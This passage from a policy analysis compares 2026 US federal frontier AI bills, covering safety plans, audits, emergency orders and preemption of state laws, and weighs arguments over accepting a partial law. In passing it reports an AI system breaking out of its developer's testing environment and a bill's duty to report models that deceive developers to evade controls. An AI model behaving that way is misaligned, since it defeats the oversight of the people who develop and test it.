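A confidentiality clause could also weaken enforcement. If a company gave CAISI information under the center's general duties, no government could use that information to regulate the activity it described. Those duties include reviewing audits, so a company might argue that regulators can't use its audit report. However, the separate audit section provides for enforcement, which weakens that argument.

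Each violation could bring a civil fine of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a new violation, so a company that ignored one requirement for a year could owe $365 million. That would be 73% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but less than 1% for one with $50 billion.

The US attorney general could sue for these fines or ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general could do the same if they signed up to receive the reports. But once the federal government sued over a violation, a state's lawsuit over the same violation would have to pause until the federal case ended, so a slow federal case could hold up a state that was more determined to enforce the rules.

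### Which state laws the June draft displaces

In exchange for these duties, the draft would bar states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This clause covers all AI models, not just the frontier models subject to the federal duties. It exempts laws of general applicability, common law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on what happens once a model is in use.

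The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as raising the leading state laws to nationwide standards. According to Roll Call, the office named five laws:

- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, would be preempted.
- So would a part of California's SB 942 on watermarking, the marking of AI-generated content so that people can identify it.
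- The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

Roll Call notes that the draft does not distinguish between the two terms. All five laws would lose their force to the extent that they regulated development. The draft includes federal replacements for the frontier laws but no close equivalent to the training data summaries.

Bullock thinks the real list is longer. He says the clause would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law that, among other things, prohibits developing AI systems with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. He says the same of Colorado's law on automated decisions and some California privacy regulations.

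The section-by-section summary on Obernolte's website mentions a three-year sunset only for this clause, but the draft's sections on safety plans, audits and CAISI would expire at the same time. Since companies would have a year to publish their plans and hire auditors, states would give up their powers for three years in return for about two years of the main federal duties. One advantage of the shared expiry date for advocates is that companies would also have a reason to return to negotiations, since they would lose their uniform national rule if Congress failed to renew the law.

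### Where development ends and deployment begins

The draft would preempt state regulation of AI "development", which it defines as everything a developer does to a model before release, including setting training goals, adjusting the model's weights and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The sponsors presented the clause as narrow because states could still regulate deployment, the stage at which people can use a model. But decisions made during development largely determine how a model behaves after release, so a state rule about a model's behavior may also be a rule about its training.

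Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is one of many state laws that try to protect children from harmful chatbots. Bullock explains that these laws seem to regulate deployment, because they place duties on the businesses that operate chatbots, but that companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train the models. For example, if a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm when talking to a child, a company could filter out some harmful replies, but to prevent them reliably it might have to retrain the model, which is development.

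A court could uphold such a law under a facial test, which considers only the wording, because the wording regulates operators. It could instead strike the law down under a functional test, which considers what companies must do in practice, because the law dictates how they train their models.

Bullock expects courts to prefer the functional test, and his main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California instead banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". The Court reasoned that a state could otherwise impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on sales.

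The precedent is not decisive, because the federal meat law uses broader language than the June draft. The draft's phrase, "specifically regulating", is narrower than "relating to", which courts have read very widely in other statutes. But it is broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on junk email, which displaces only state laws that name the forbidden subject. Idaho's law might survive in full, or a court might keep its rules about operators and strike those that require retraining, and only a lawsuit would settle the question.

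The two parties disagreed over whether to narrow or broaden the preemption. Child safety groups feared losing laws like Idaho's without an adequate federal replacement, while Transformer reported that some senior Republicans already considered the preemption too narrow.

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). July 23 was a Thursday, but Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill was introduced on a Tuesday, and the bill's text has a printing date of July 22. The bill went to the House science committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan.

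The sponsors dropped the sections on schools, jobs and research, along with CAISI's $100 million a year. They gave CAISI's regulatory work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security but did not authorize a budget for the office.

The bill text on Trahan's website creates new tiers of companies. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish safety plans and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they are following those plans. Only very large developers need a licensed auditor to judge whether the plans are adequate. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish model reports and report incidents, even if it has no revenue.

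The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Developers may well learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, and Congress would then have to pass another law to cover those models.

Some duties became stricter than in the June draft. The department would have to set minimum standards for safety plans within 180 days, whereas the June draft only allowed it to. Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. They would also have to report a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers would normally send the government a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. The public would see redacted audit reports, which the June draft kept confidential.

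Other duties became weaker. A failed safeguard would no longer count as a critical safety incident unless it led to one of the listed events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control. Regulators might therefore hear less about near misses. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". The developer would probably have to report such an escape as a loss of control, but the bill does not define that phrase.

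The new bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection, which covered only people who reported violations of federal AI law. The bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, so Americans for Responsible Innovation slightly overstated the problem when it complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations at all. But the bill would not protect an employee who made such a report from losing their job.

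The sponsors did not add the direct requirement that Trahan's aide had described, and the bill still has no express duty to carry out the recommendations. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its auditor how it was responding to them, and the auditor would then have a week to judge the response. The bill also sets no fixed date for the first of these reviews. Companies would have a year from the day the department first licensed an auditor that could take on a client, so a slow department could delay the reviews indefinitely.

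### The power to stop a model

The largest addition would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who concluded that a model posed such a risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, so an audit could lead to an emergency order.

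The secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but in an urgent case the order could come first. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

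A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding about the danger. Companies could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

This is a stronger power than OpenAI wanted. Transformer reported that the company proposed mandatory federal testing of the most capable models in June but opposed letting CAISI approve or block releases. The bill would not create a licensing system, though, since developers would not need permission to release a model. The secretary would have to learn of the danger in time and then choose to act. An auditor's referral would only require the secretary to consider an order.

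The bill would also limit the government's power by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No such limit existed on June 12, when the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock called the legal basis potentially questionable and said the company had received no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have been entitled to a hearing, and the government would have had to show that the danger was both catastrophic and imminent.

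### Which state laws the FRONTIER Act displaces

The new preemption clause no longer distinguishes between development and deployment. It would displace only state requirements for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, mainly those on catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms caused by AI, so Idaho's law would probably survive. California's training data law probably would too, because its disclosures have little to do with catastrophic risk.

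The bill's effect on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois is less clear. It would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these subjects, but it does not define "new". The three states could keep enforcing their existing laws if "new" means new since the federal law passed, but not if it means anything beyond the federal rules. Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, assumed that the bill would override state laws immediately. The sponsors' aim of a uniform national standard supports that reading.

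A summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes the clause as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". This is close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock and others had asked for, but the clause would also block some state rules that have no federal equivalent. States could not require developers to report a serious failure of a safeguard, which the federal bill no longer requires. They also could not require outside audits of catastrophic-risk practices at smaller developers, which the federal audit rules would not cover.

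The clause does not mention laws that directly require safety measures. A state might still be able to ban the release of a model that failed a particular safety test, although it could not make developers hire an outside auditor to prove compliance. Developers would probably challenge such a ban, and they could point to a provision that protects state rules on the use of AI only if those rules place no substantive obligations on developers during training, testing or release.

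The FRONTIER Act has no sunset, so Congress would not have to renew its federal duties after three years, but its limits on the states would also last until Congress changed them.

### What the Senate was considering

Press accounts of the Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft rely on unnamed sources, and the negotiators were still arguing over the terms. Reuters reported the idea of letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm, which resembles a legal duty of care. A company that published a plan and followed it could still break the law if the plan was unreasonable, which would close the gap in both House texts.

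Under the FRONTIER Act, the government must show that a model is dangerous before it can intervene. If the Senate draft let the secretary demand proof, the burden would shift to developers, who would have to show that they had been careful. The effect would depend largely on how courts or regulators defined "reasonable steps", since companies disagree about what precautions are adequate.

Stan reported a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, and both are just as uncertain. Without a text, advocates could not tell whether the government would have to act before a model's release, what evidence it would need, or which state laws the override would cover. The power to block models could be much stronger than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders or nearly identical to them. The preemption could be as narrow as the July bill's or as broad as the 2025 moratorium's.

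The table compares the two published texts with what reporters learned about the Senate draft.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Senate draft (unnamed sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties** | Safety plans above $500 million in yearly revenue; model reports; incident reports within 15 days | Safety plans for large developers; model reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Possible duty to prove reasonable steps to prevent harm |
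| **Auditor powers** | Licensed auditors judge plans and recommend fixes; no express duty to obey | Same for very large developers; auditors must refer imminent catastrophic risks to the commerce secretary | Unknown |
| **Power to stop a release** | None based on danger alone; courts can order compliance with the act's duties | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Federal power to block unsafe models; details unknown |
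| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day for most safety duties; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, with possible prison | Unknown |
| **Preemption** | State laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | New state obligations on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws; scope unknown |
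| **Sunset** | Three years for preemption, safety plans, audits and CAISI | None | Unknown |

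## Why accept a partial law now?

Dean Ball and Anton Leicht made the case for a deal in October 2025, eight months before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. Ball thought the states were regulating AI too early and wanted them to pause. Leicht warned safety advocates that their bargaining position was about to get worse.

### Ball's three-year bargain

Ball wrote his proposal as a complete bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, with two main disclosure duties. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years would have to publish a safety plan. The plan would explain how they test for dangerous capabilities, what precautions they take, and when they would stop training or releasing a model. Developers of language models with at least 25 million monthly US users, or of models made mainly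 for children, would have to publish a "model specification" explaining how they intend their models to behave and how they protect minors. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, would enforce both duties.

In return, for three years states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure, or mental health. States could still regulate how schools, doctors and businesses use AI, and people harmed by an AI system could still sue under ordinary negligence law. The FRONTIER Act later used the phrase "new substantive obligations" too, and Ball's draft also leaves "new" undefined.

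Ball explained his reasons in *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He thought the risks of cyberattacks and engineered pathogens were large enough to justify "modest policy action", but he also thought detailed government rules would probably do more harm than good. Since Americans did not yet agree on what AI law should achieve, he wanted to give them three years to work it out.

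He also told the industry that the disclosure duties were about the least it could hope to give up in exchange for three years of preemption. He noted that most frontier developers already wrote safety plans, and he had based the safety-plan duty on a law California had just passed. Safety advocates would therefore have gained little they didn't already have. No auditor or agency would have judged whether a company's plan was any good.

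Ball's terms were better for advocates than the bills that followed in two ways. He would have let the limits on the states expire after three years but made the federal duties permanent, whereas the June 2026 draft would end both together. He also based the threshold for safety plans on research spending alone, so that it would cover companies like Safe Superintelligence, which is spending heavily on research and plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence. Both House bills exempt a company with no revenue from publishing a safety plan.

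### Leicht's case for an early deal

A week after Ball's post, Leicht endorsed the trade in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* but asked for more on safety. He doubted that advocates would risk their alliances for a federal copy of California's law, since they did not expect to lose the state law anyway. He suggested adding at least some light testing of models before release, or a few rules for frontier companies as a whole. In exchange, safety groups would accept preemption on some subjects besides frontier safety and would not add their allies' causes to the bill.

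Leicht described two contests. In the first, safety advocates face people who want AI to develop faster, and growing public unease about AI helps the advocates. In the second, both groups compete for attention with much larger interests, such as child safety organizations and labor unions, and both lose. Unions and child safety organizations will help defeat a moratorium on state laws because it threatens the laws they favor. But they have little reason to fight for a clause about biological weapons, and negotiators tend to cut clauses that nobody powerful defends.

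He advised both sides to start talking in private. If the talks became public and then failed, safety groups would have damaged their allies' trust and gained nothing. That risk is one of the main arguments for holding out. Hashim replied the same month that the proposed preemption was far too broad.

Leicht admitted that Congress might pass nothing even if the two camps agreed. In November 2025 Bullock, writing for LawAI, thought this was the most likely outcome. That December, nomadsvagabonds pointed out in *Friendly Fire* that three attempts to stop state AI laws had come with no federal standards to replace them. The objection is fair for the budget and defense bills, but the third attempt was Trump's executive order, which could not have written such standards into law. Safety advocates could have offered a deal in late 2025, but they had none to accept until the Obernolte-Trahan draft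 in June.

Leicht kept writing about the politics of AI in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, including an April 2026 essay subtitled "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". His argument and Ball's rest on several claims about politics and technology, some of which can now be checked against more than a year of events.

### Has frontier risk lost out to other AI issues?

Leicht expected safety groups to lose bargaining power as voters began to care about AI for other reasons. He was right that other AI issues would dominate. The most prominent in the November 2026 election was data centers, the large buildings of computers that run AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Anger over data centers also helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash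 Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

A CNN poll in September found that more than 75% of Americans were worried about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). That figure combines people who worry about losing control of AI with people who worry about their electricity bills, so it doesn't measure support for a frontier safety law. The June offer to trade preemption for child safety bills, with nothing on frontier risk, was also close to what Leicht had feared.

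But the safety groups' position did not weaken as Leicht predicted. He had seen "no obvious mechanisms" by which frontier safety would become a bigger political issue, and he doubted that alarming incidents would be enough. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift after that among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. In September, warnings from AI company employees made the Senate talks more urgent.

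The terms on offer also improved, and a group that turned down Ball's draft of October 2025 saw a much better offer nine months later. Ball's draft contained disclosure duties, and Leicht's minimum added light testing or a few company-wide rules. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 provides for licensed auditors, incident reports within 72 hours and emergency orders to stop a dangerous model, and it limits state law on fewer subjects than Ball's draft does.

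Leicht's defenders can answer that Congress has enacted none of it. The incidents changed the drafts, but they didn't persuade Speaker Johnson or President Trump to support a law, and many members of the next Congress won their seats while voters were angry about data centers. His prediction could still come true in Congress. But events have so far weakened the claim that advocates had to settle in 2025 because later offers would be worse.

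### What the super PACs achieved

Leicht's second warning was about Leading the Future, the network of super PACs that favors light national regulation. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The network's founders modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

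Leicht thought the network might not need to spend much. It could phone congressional offices, mention its $100 million, and name safety groups to avoid. Few voters cared about frontier safety, so most offices would have no reason to risk working with those groups. He also thought safety donors could not fully solve the problem with money, because they could not protect every lawmaker the network might threaten.

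The following week, Leicht argued in *The Devil You Know* that the same money might disappoint the industry. Fairshake had succeeded because voters ignored its issue, so lawmakers lost nothing by giving in. Voters do care about AI and jobs, so a threat alone would not keep politicians quiet. The two essays are consistent only if frontier safety stays obscure while other AI issues become prominent.

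Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the news outlet NOTUS, and the total passed $140 million by April (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). Its opponent, Public First, planned to spend about half as much. Brad Carson told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public opinion than $100 million and 15%.

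By late June, safety groups had outspent the industry side, nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Transformer figures reported by Fortune (2026). *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle.

The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, and the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts the total from AI groups on his side at nearly $19 million. When Bores entered the race, Hashim had written in *The AI midterms have already begun* that campaigns like his would test whether industry money would crush AI safety candidates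 or whether they would find grassroots support. Bores finished a close second.

The result is hard to call a victory for the industry because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. But Leading the Future may have cared more about other politicians than about this seat. Before the vote, Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that she thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to candidates who were considering a position on AI regulation. Those candidates saw $8 million spent attacking Bores, but also twice as much spent defending him.

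By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. These records are weak evidence of influence if a super PAC picks candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the super PAC Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

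Leading the Future was cautious in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. The table shows races that were competitive or drew heavy spending, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Result |
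|---|---|---|---|
| **New York 12th District (Democratic primary)** | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| **South Carolina Senate** | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including an allied group's money | None reported | Graham lost |
| **Montana 1st District** | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded |
| **North Carolina 1st District** | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | None reported | Buckhout lost in November |
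| **Florida 25th District** | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| **Colorado 8th District** | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| **Nebraska Senate** | None reported | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| **Alabama 2nd District** | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |

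In the seven November contests, Leading the Future's side won one of four and Public First's side won two of four. Public First called the election "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own record was only slightly better. It was a bad night for Republicans in general, and most of those whom either network supported in close races lost. The money may even have hurt Graham in South Carolina, where her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". (White counts about $4.1 million in AI spending for Graham, somewhat less than Sataua.)

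Fairshake's reputation suffered too. It had claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, but Brown won a seat back in 2026 despite $64 million in crypto spending against him. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the crypto super PACs. Leicht expected Leading the Future to benefit from some of that fear, so the Ohio result also weakens his argument. In October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

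Deterrence is difficult to measure because it succeeds when a lawmaker decides to do nothing. Some offices may have stopped meeting safety groups without anyone else noticing. But Leading the Future still had $31 million available in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and that same month members of both parties introduced the strongest House bill yet. Two months later, senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models. The threat of its spending evidently did not keep Congress away from the subject, so events have weakened this part of Leicht's case most. The network can still raise more money for 2028, and victories in a few well-chosen races could restore its influence.

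### Building the ability to regulate

Another argument is that even a modest law would start building institutions that a stronger one would need. A government can't judge a company's safety plan without people who understand frontier models, auditors who know what to look for, and a secure way to receive confidential information. If Congress waits for a catastrophe before putting these in place, they will not be ready in time.

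*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends independent audits of frontier developers' claims about safety and security. In other industries, independent auditors examine private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for governments, recommends reporting rules partly because officials would learn how to collect, analyze and share sensitive information about AI. It argues that if transformative AI could arrive within years, nearly any step that improves the odds of a good outcome is worth taking.

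For example, officials might learn from incident reports. At first, they wouldn't know which reports mattered. After a year or two, they could compare companies, recognize serious failures sooner and write better standards for auditors. Congress could then use this evidence if it considered a stronger law, although whether first laws usually lead to stronger ones is a separate question.

How much oversight capacity a law would build depends on its text. Ball's draft would have added little, because it gave enforcement to an existing agency and created no licensed auditors. The June 2026 draft authorized money for CAISI, but the FRONTIER Act has no budget for its new office, which could have important duties and hardly any staff.

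Opponents of preemption can accept all this and still reject the trade, because building federal expertise does not require weakening state law. Congress could fund CAISI and license auditors while California kept enforcing its own rules. For this reason, the Demand Progress coalition wanted Congress to consider the audit rules separately. A law that displaced state rules before the federal auditors were ready could temporarily leave the country with less oversight.

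Carson expects the federal audit system to take years to build. If he is right, Congress should start soon but keep state laws in force until the system works, as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute proposed. Events since October 2025 have made the need for expertise more obvious. No one can yet confirm that a partial law would supply it, because Congress hasn't passed one.

### The cost of waiting

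Leicht warned advocates against waiting for the Congress that takes office in January 2027. He wrote that this was a long time away in generations of AI models, and he worried even more about how politicized AI would be by then. Events have supported his view that AI changes quickly. In the 14 months after his essay, Anthropic announced Mythos, the administration forced the company to withdraw its Fable 5 model from public use, and AI agents broke into public websites and systems.

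The harm from waiting also depends on what the rejected law would have done in the meantime. If Congress had passed Ball's draft on the last day of 2025, the first safety plans would have been due 180 days later, at the end of June 2026, more than two months after the Mythos announcement. They would have resembled the plans California already required. Federal officials would have gained no new power to stop a model, so going without that law for a year probably did very little harm.

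Waiting does more harm when the proposed law is better. A year without the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could matter a great deal if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Passing the law a year later would probably also delay the first reviews of companies' safety plans by a year. The argument for acting quickly is therefore much stronger for the July 2026 bill than it was for Ball's.

Rapid AI progress can also be a reason to refuse a law that Congress will find hard to change. The FRONTIER Act's limits on the states have no end date, so if smaller companies learned to build dangerous models cheaply, states could not extend audit rules to them. Delay improved the text considerably in the nine months after October 2025, but much of the improvement followed alarming events that nobody should count on happening again.

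Whether to accept a partial law now depends a lot on when advocates expect catastrophically dangerous models. Someone who expects them within two years would reasonably accept a flawed emergency power now, because they think there may be no time to use a better one. Advocates who expect them in 15 years have more reason to worry about permanent limits on the states.

### What only the federal government can do

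A state can require an AI company to publish a safety plan, but it can't control chip exports, negotiate with China or direct the intelligence agencies. If a model helped someone release a pathogen in Ohio, some of the people at risk would live outside the state that regulated the model's developer. These limits give safety advocates a better reason for wanting federal law than the one in Ball's draft, which would have had Congress declare that different state rules fragment companies' safety practices and hold back innovation.

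The Fable 5 case partly supports this argument. The administration restricted the model with export controls, which no state can impose. But it did so without a new law, so the federal government already has some power to act in an emergency.

Schneier and Sanders argue in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that states are a better place to try out AI rules, because state governments are closer to the public and Congress could compare the states' results before writing a national law. Ball disagreed because he expected so many different laws to distract developers and eventually hold the technology back.

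State experiments make the most sense when mistakes are visible and reversible. If a state's rule on AI in hiring works badly, the state can repeal it and its neighbors can learn from the failure. Those remedies are less reassuring when the risk is a catastrophe that might happen only once. Since October 2025, AI models' new hacking abilities and the administration's own emergency action have strengthened the case for federal powers over frontier AI.

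But advocates can want those powers without thinking that states should lose theirs. Congress could authorize emergency orders, or require location checks on AI chips, and leave every state AI law in place. The three main proposals of 2026 combined federal duties with preemption because their sponsors needed support from members who wanted uniform national rules. Preemption is a concession to those members, so advocates who want the federal powers should accept it only if they think Congress would refuse to grant the powers without it.

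## Why hold out for a stronger law?

Most people who would hold out also want a federal law. They think a bad one would be hard to undo and that safety groups can get better terms by refusing it. Shakeel Hashim made this case against Leicht and Ball in October 2025. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the June 2026 House draft. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, attacked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. None of the four rejects every partial law, and Hashim proposed one.

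### Hashim's reply to Leicht and Ball

Writing in Transformer, Hashim doubted that the proposed trade could pass. Supporters of preemption had failed to find even 50 Senate votes for the moratorium, and they would probably need 60 next time. Democrats would demand exemptions for more kinds of state law, and each exemption would probably lose Republican votes. Safety groups might therefore desert their allies and get nothing in return. The moratorium came slightly closer than he suggested, since it would have survived on a tied vote if Blackburn had kept to her deal.

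The June 2026 draft met resistance from both parties, much as he had predicted. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms, he reported in Transformer, and House Republican leaders were skeptical too. A few members of each party then agreed on the FRONTIER Act, which has narrow preemption, but that is still far short of the 60 senators needed to overcome a filibuster.

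Hashim also thought Leicht had exaggerated the danger from industry super PACs. He attributed the reputation of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund, mostly to marketing, and the 2026 election results support his view.

He proposed a narrower trade. Congress would require transparency from frontier developers, formally authorize CAISI and perhaps set up a testing regime, and the states would lose authority over those subjects only. He agreed with Leicht and Ball that advocates should try to get something into law soon, and disagreed with them mainly about how much state authority to give up in return.

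By June 2026 he had moved closer to their position. He called the Obernolte-Trahan draft "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet" and took Leicht's warning about delay seriously. He wrote that waiting for a Democratic Congress to pass something better "could be a very expensive price to pay". He did not say outright that advocates should accept the draft, and he suspected that their choice would make little practical difference because they would not decide the bill's fate. Mowshowitz, in *AI #172*, was less enthusiastic and thought the bill serious but apparently weak.

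### The states' freedom to go further

Carson and Steinhauser both objected to the June draft's preemption. Steinhauser said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it overrides. Anyone can check this on the day a bill passes by comparing it with those laws, but checking it for later years is harder because it means guessing what the states would have done without preemption.

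A federal law that limits how strict state laws can be could block stronger laws later. California required large developers to publish safety plans, and Illinois then added outside audits to check that companies follow theirs. A federal ceiling at California's level would have stopped Illinois from doing this. The June draft of the federal bill went further than Illinois by asking auditors to judge whether the plans are adequate. If its sponsors were building on the Illinois law, an earlier ceiling might have prevented that stronger federal proposal too.

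Hashim raised the same problem in June. He expected preemption to stop states from tightening their frontier safety rules, so every later improvement would have to come from the federal level, "which has thus far yielded no wins".

But a ceiling does less harm if someone other than Congress can raise it. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write minimum standards for safety plans, and a future administration could presumably make them stricter. An expiration date would also limit the harm. And states may not use some of the authority that advocates want to protect, especially while the Justice Department is looking for state AI laws to challenge. Carson's objection is therefore strongest against a bill that writes its standards into the statute, overrides the states on the same subjects and never expires.

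The two groups opposed the June draft but still sought smaller federal measures. That same week, they joined the AI Policy Network in asking congressional leaders to use the defense bill to require a "human in the loop" for autonomous weapons. Such a rule would not take any authority away from the states.

### Would a weak law settle the matter?

Another fear is that Congress would pass a weak law and then move on. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the policy window seemed wide open and that Anthropic's bill "could slam it shut".

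A partial law could make a stronger one harder to pass in several ways. Members of Congress who voted for it could tell worried constituents that they had dealt with AI safety. Committees would turn to other subjects. Above all, advocates would have given up their best bargaining chip, federal preemption of state AI laws. Developers and their supporters in Congress want preemption badly enough to accept some safety duties for it, but once they have it permanently, they have little reason to accept more.

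A sunset clause like the one in the June draft would preserve some of this leverage. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no sunset clause, so it is worse for advocates on this point.

Advocates who reject a bill to keep the policy window open may find that it closes anyway, because Congress can move on without passing anything. The Cruz-Klobuchar talks stalled even though no weak law had satisfied anyone. Another alarming incident could also bring members back to the subject even after they have passed a law. The fear that Congress will consider the question settled is most reasonable when the bill is weak, its preemption is permanent and public attention is likely to last for a while without it.

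### What public support is worth

Hashim told safety groups not to "cave while they're ahead", since voters were worried about AI and wanted it regulated. Polls do show this, but their wording matters a great deal:

- In a poll that Transformer reported in October 2025, 77% of Californians wanted the government to make AI companies test their systems for safety and plan how to limit any harm.
- In a survey of 15 large economies that Transformer reported in June 2026, Americans were the least supportive of building AI data centers, with 26% in favor.

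Only the California question was about the kind of duty in the federal bills, and it covered one heavily Democratic state. The data center question measured opposition to the buildings, and the CNN poll from September 2026 measured only general worry. None of the three shows how many people would give up state laws to get federal ones.

The California result can also support accepting a deal. Respondents wanted safety tests and a plan, and the June draft would have required developers to publish plans explaining their testing. A member of Congress could vote for that draft and truthfully say it gave the public what it asked for. Few voters are likely to care whether an auditor's recommendations are binding, so public opinion may help advocates pass a law but not strengthen it.

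Leicht responded to the polls by arguing that voters care more about other AI issues, and the election results on data centers later confirmed this. But politicians can still fear taking an unpopular position on an issue they don't rank first. In June 2026 Byron Donalds, then the front-runner for the Republican nomination for governor of Florida, said he disagreed with Trump about overriding state AI laws.

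The history of the House bill gives some support to the idea that refusing brings better offers. According to LawAI, Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would sign on to an AI bill with preemption before he persuaded Trahan. If a Democrat had accepted his first offer, Obernolte might have had less reason to include the outside audits. But Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to support the bill. Holding out kept a better offer possible, and the new model then helped bring one about.

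### Allies in the next fight

Hashim agreed with Leicht that other AI issues would probably draw attention away from frontier safety. Leicht concluded that safety groups should make a separate deal while they still could. Hashim drew the opposite conclusion, because a group whose issue few voters notice will badly need allies.

He expected a separate deal to do two kinds of damage. First, it would confirm critics' picture of safety advocates as conniving and close to industry. That accusation was already common. In the same week, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Second, safety groups would get a reputation for deserting their partners, which would make the next coalition harder to build.

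How much this second drawback matters depends on how many more policy fights there will be. Groups that expect to work on AI policy for 20 years should care a great deal about whether child safety organizations and unions trust them, while those who expect a catastrophe soon may care less. Hashim acknowledged this when he wrote that burning bridges would make sense only for people who expected no further policy fights.

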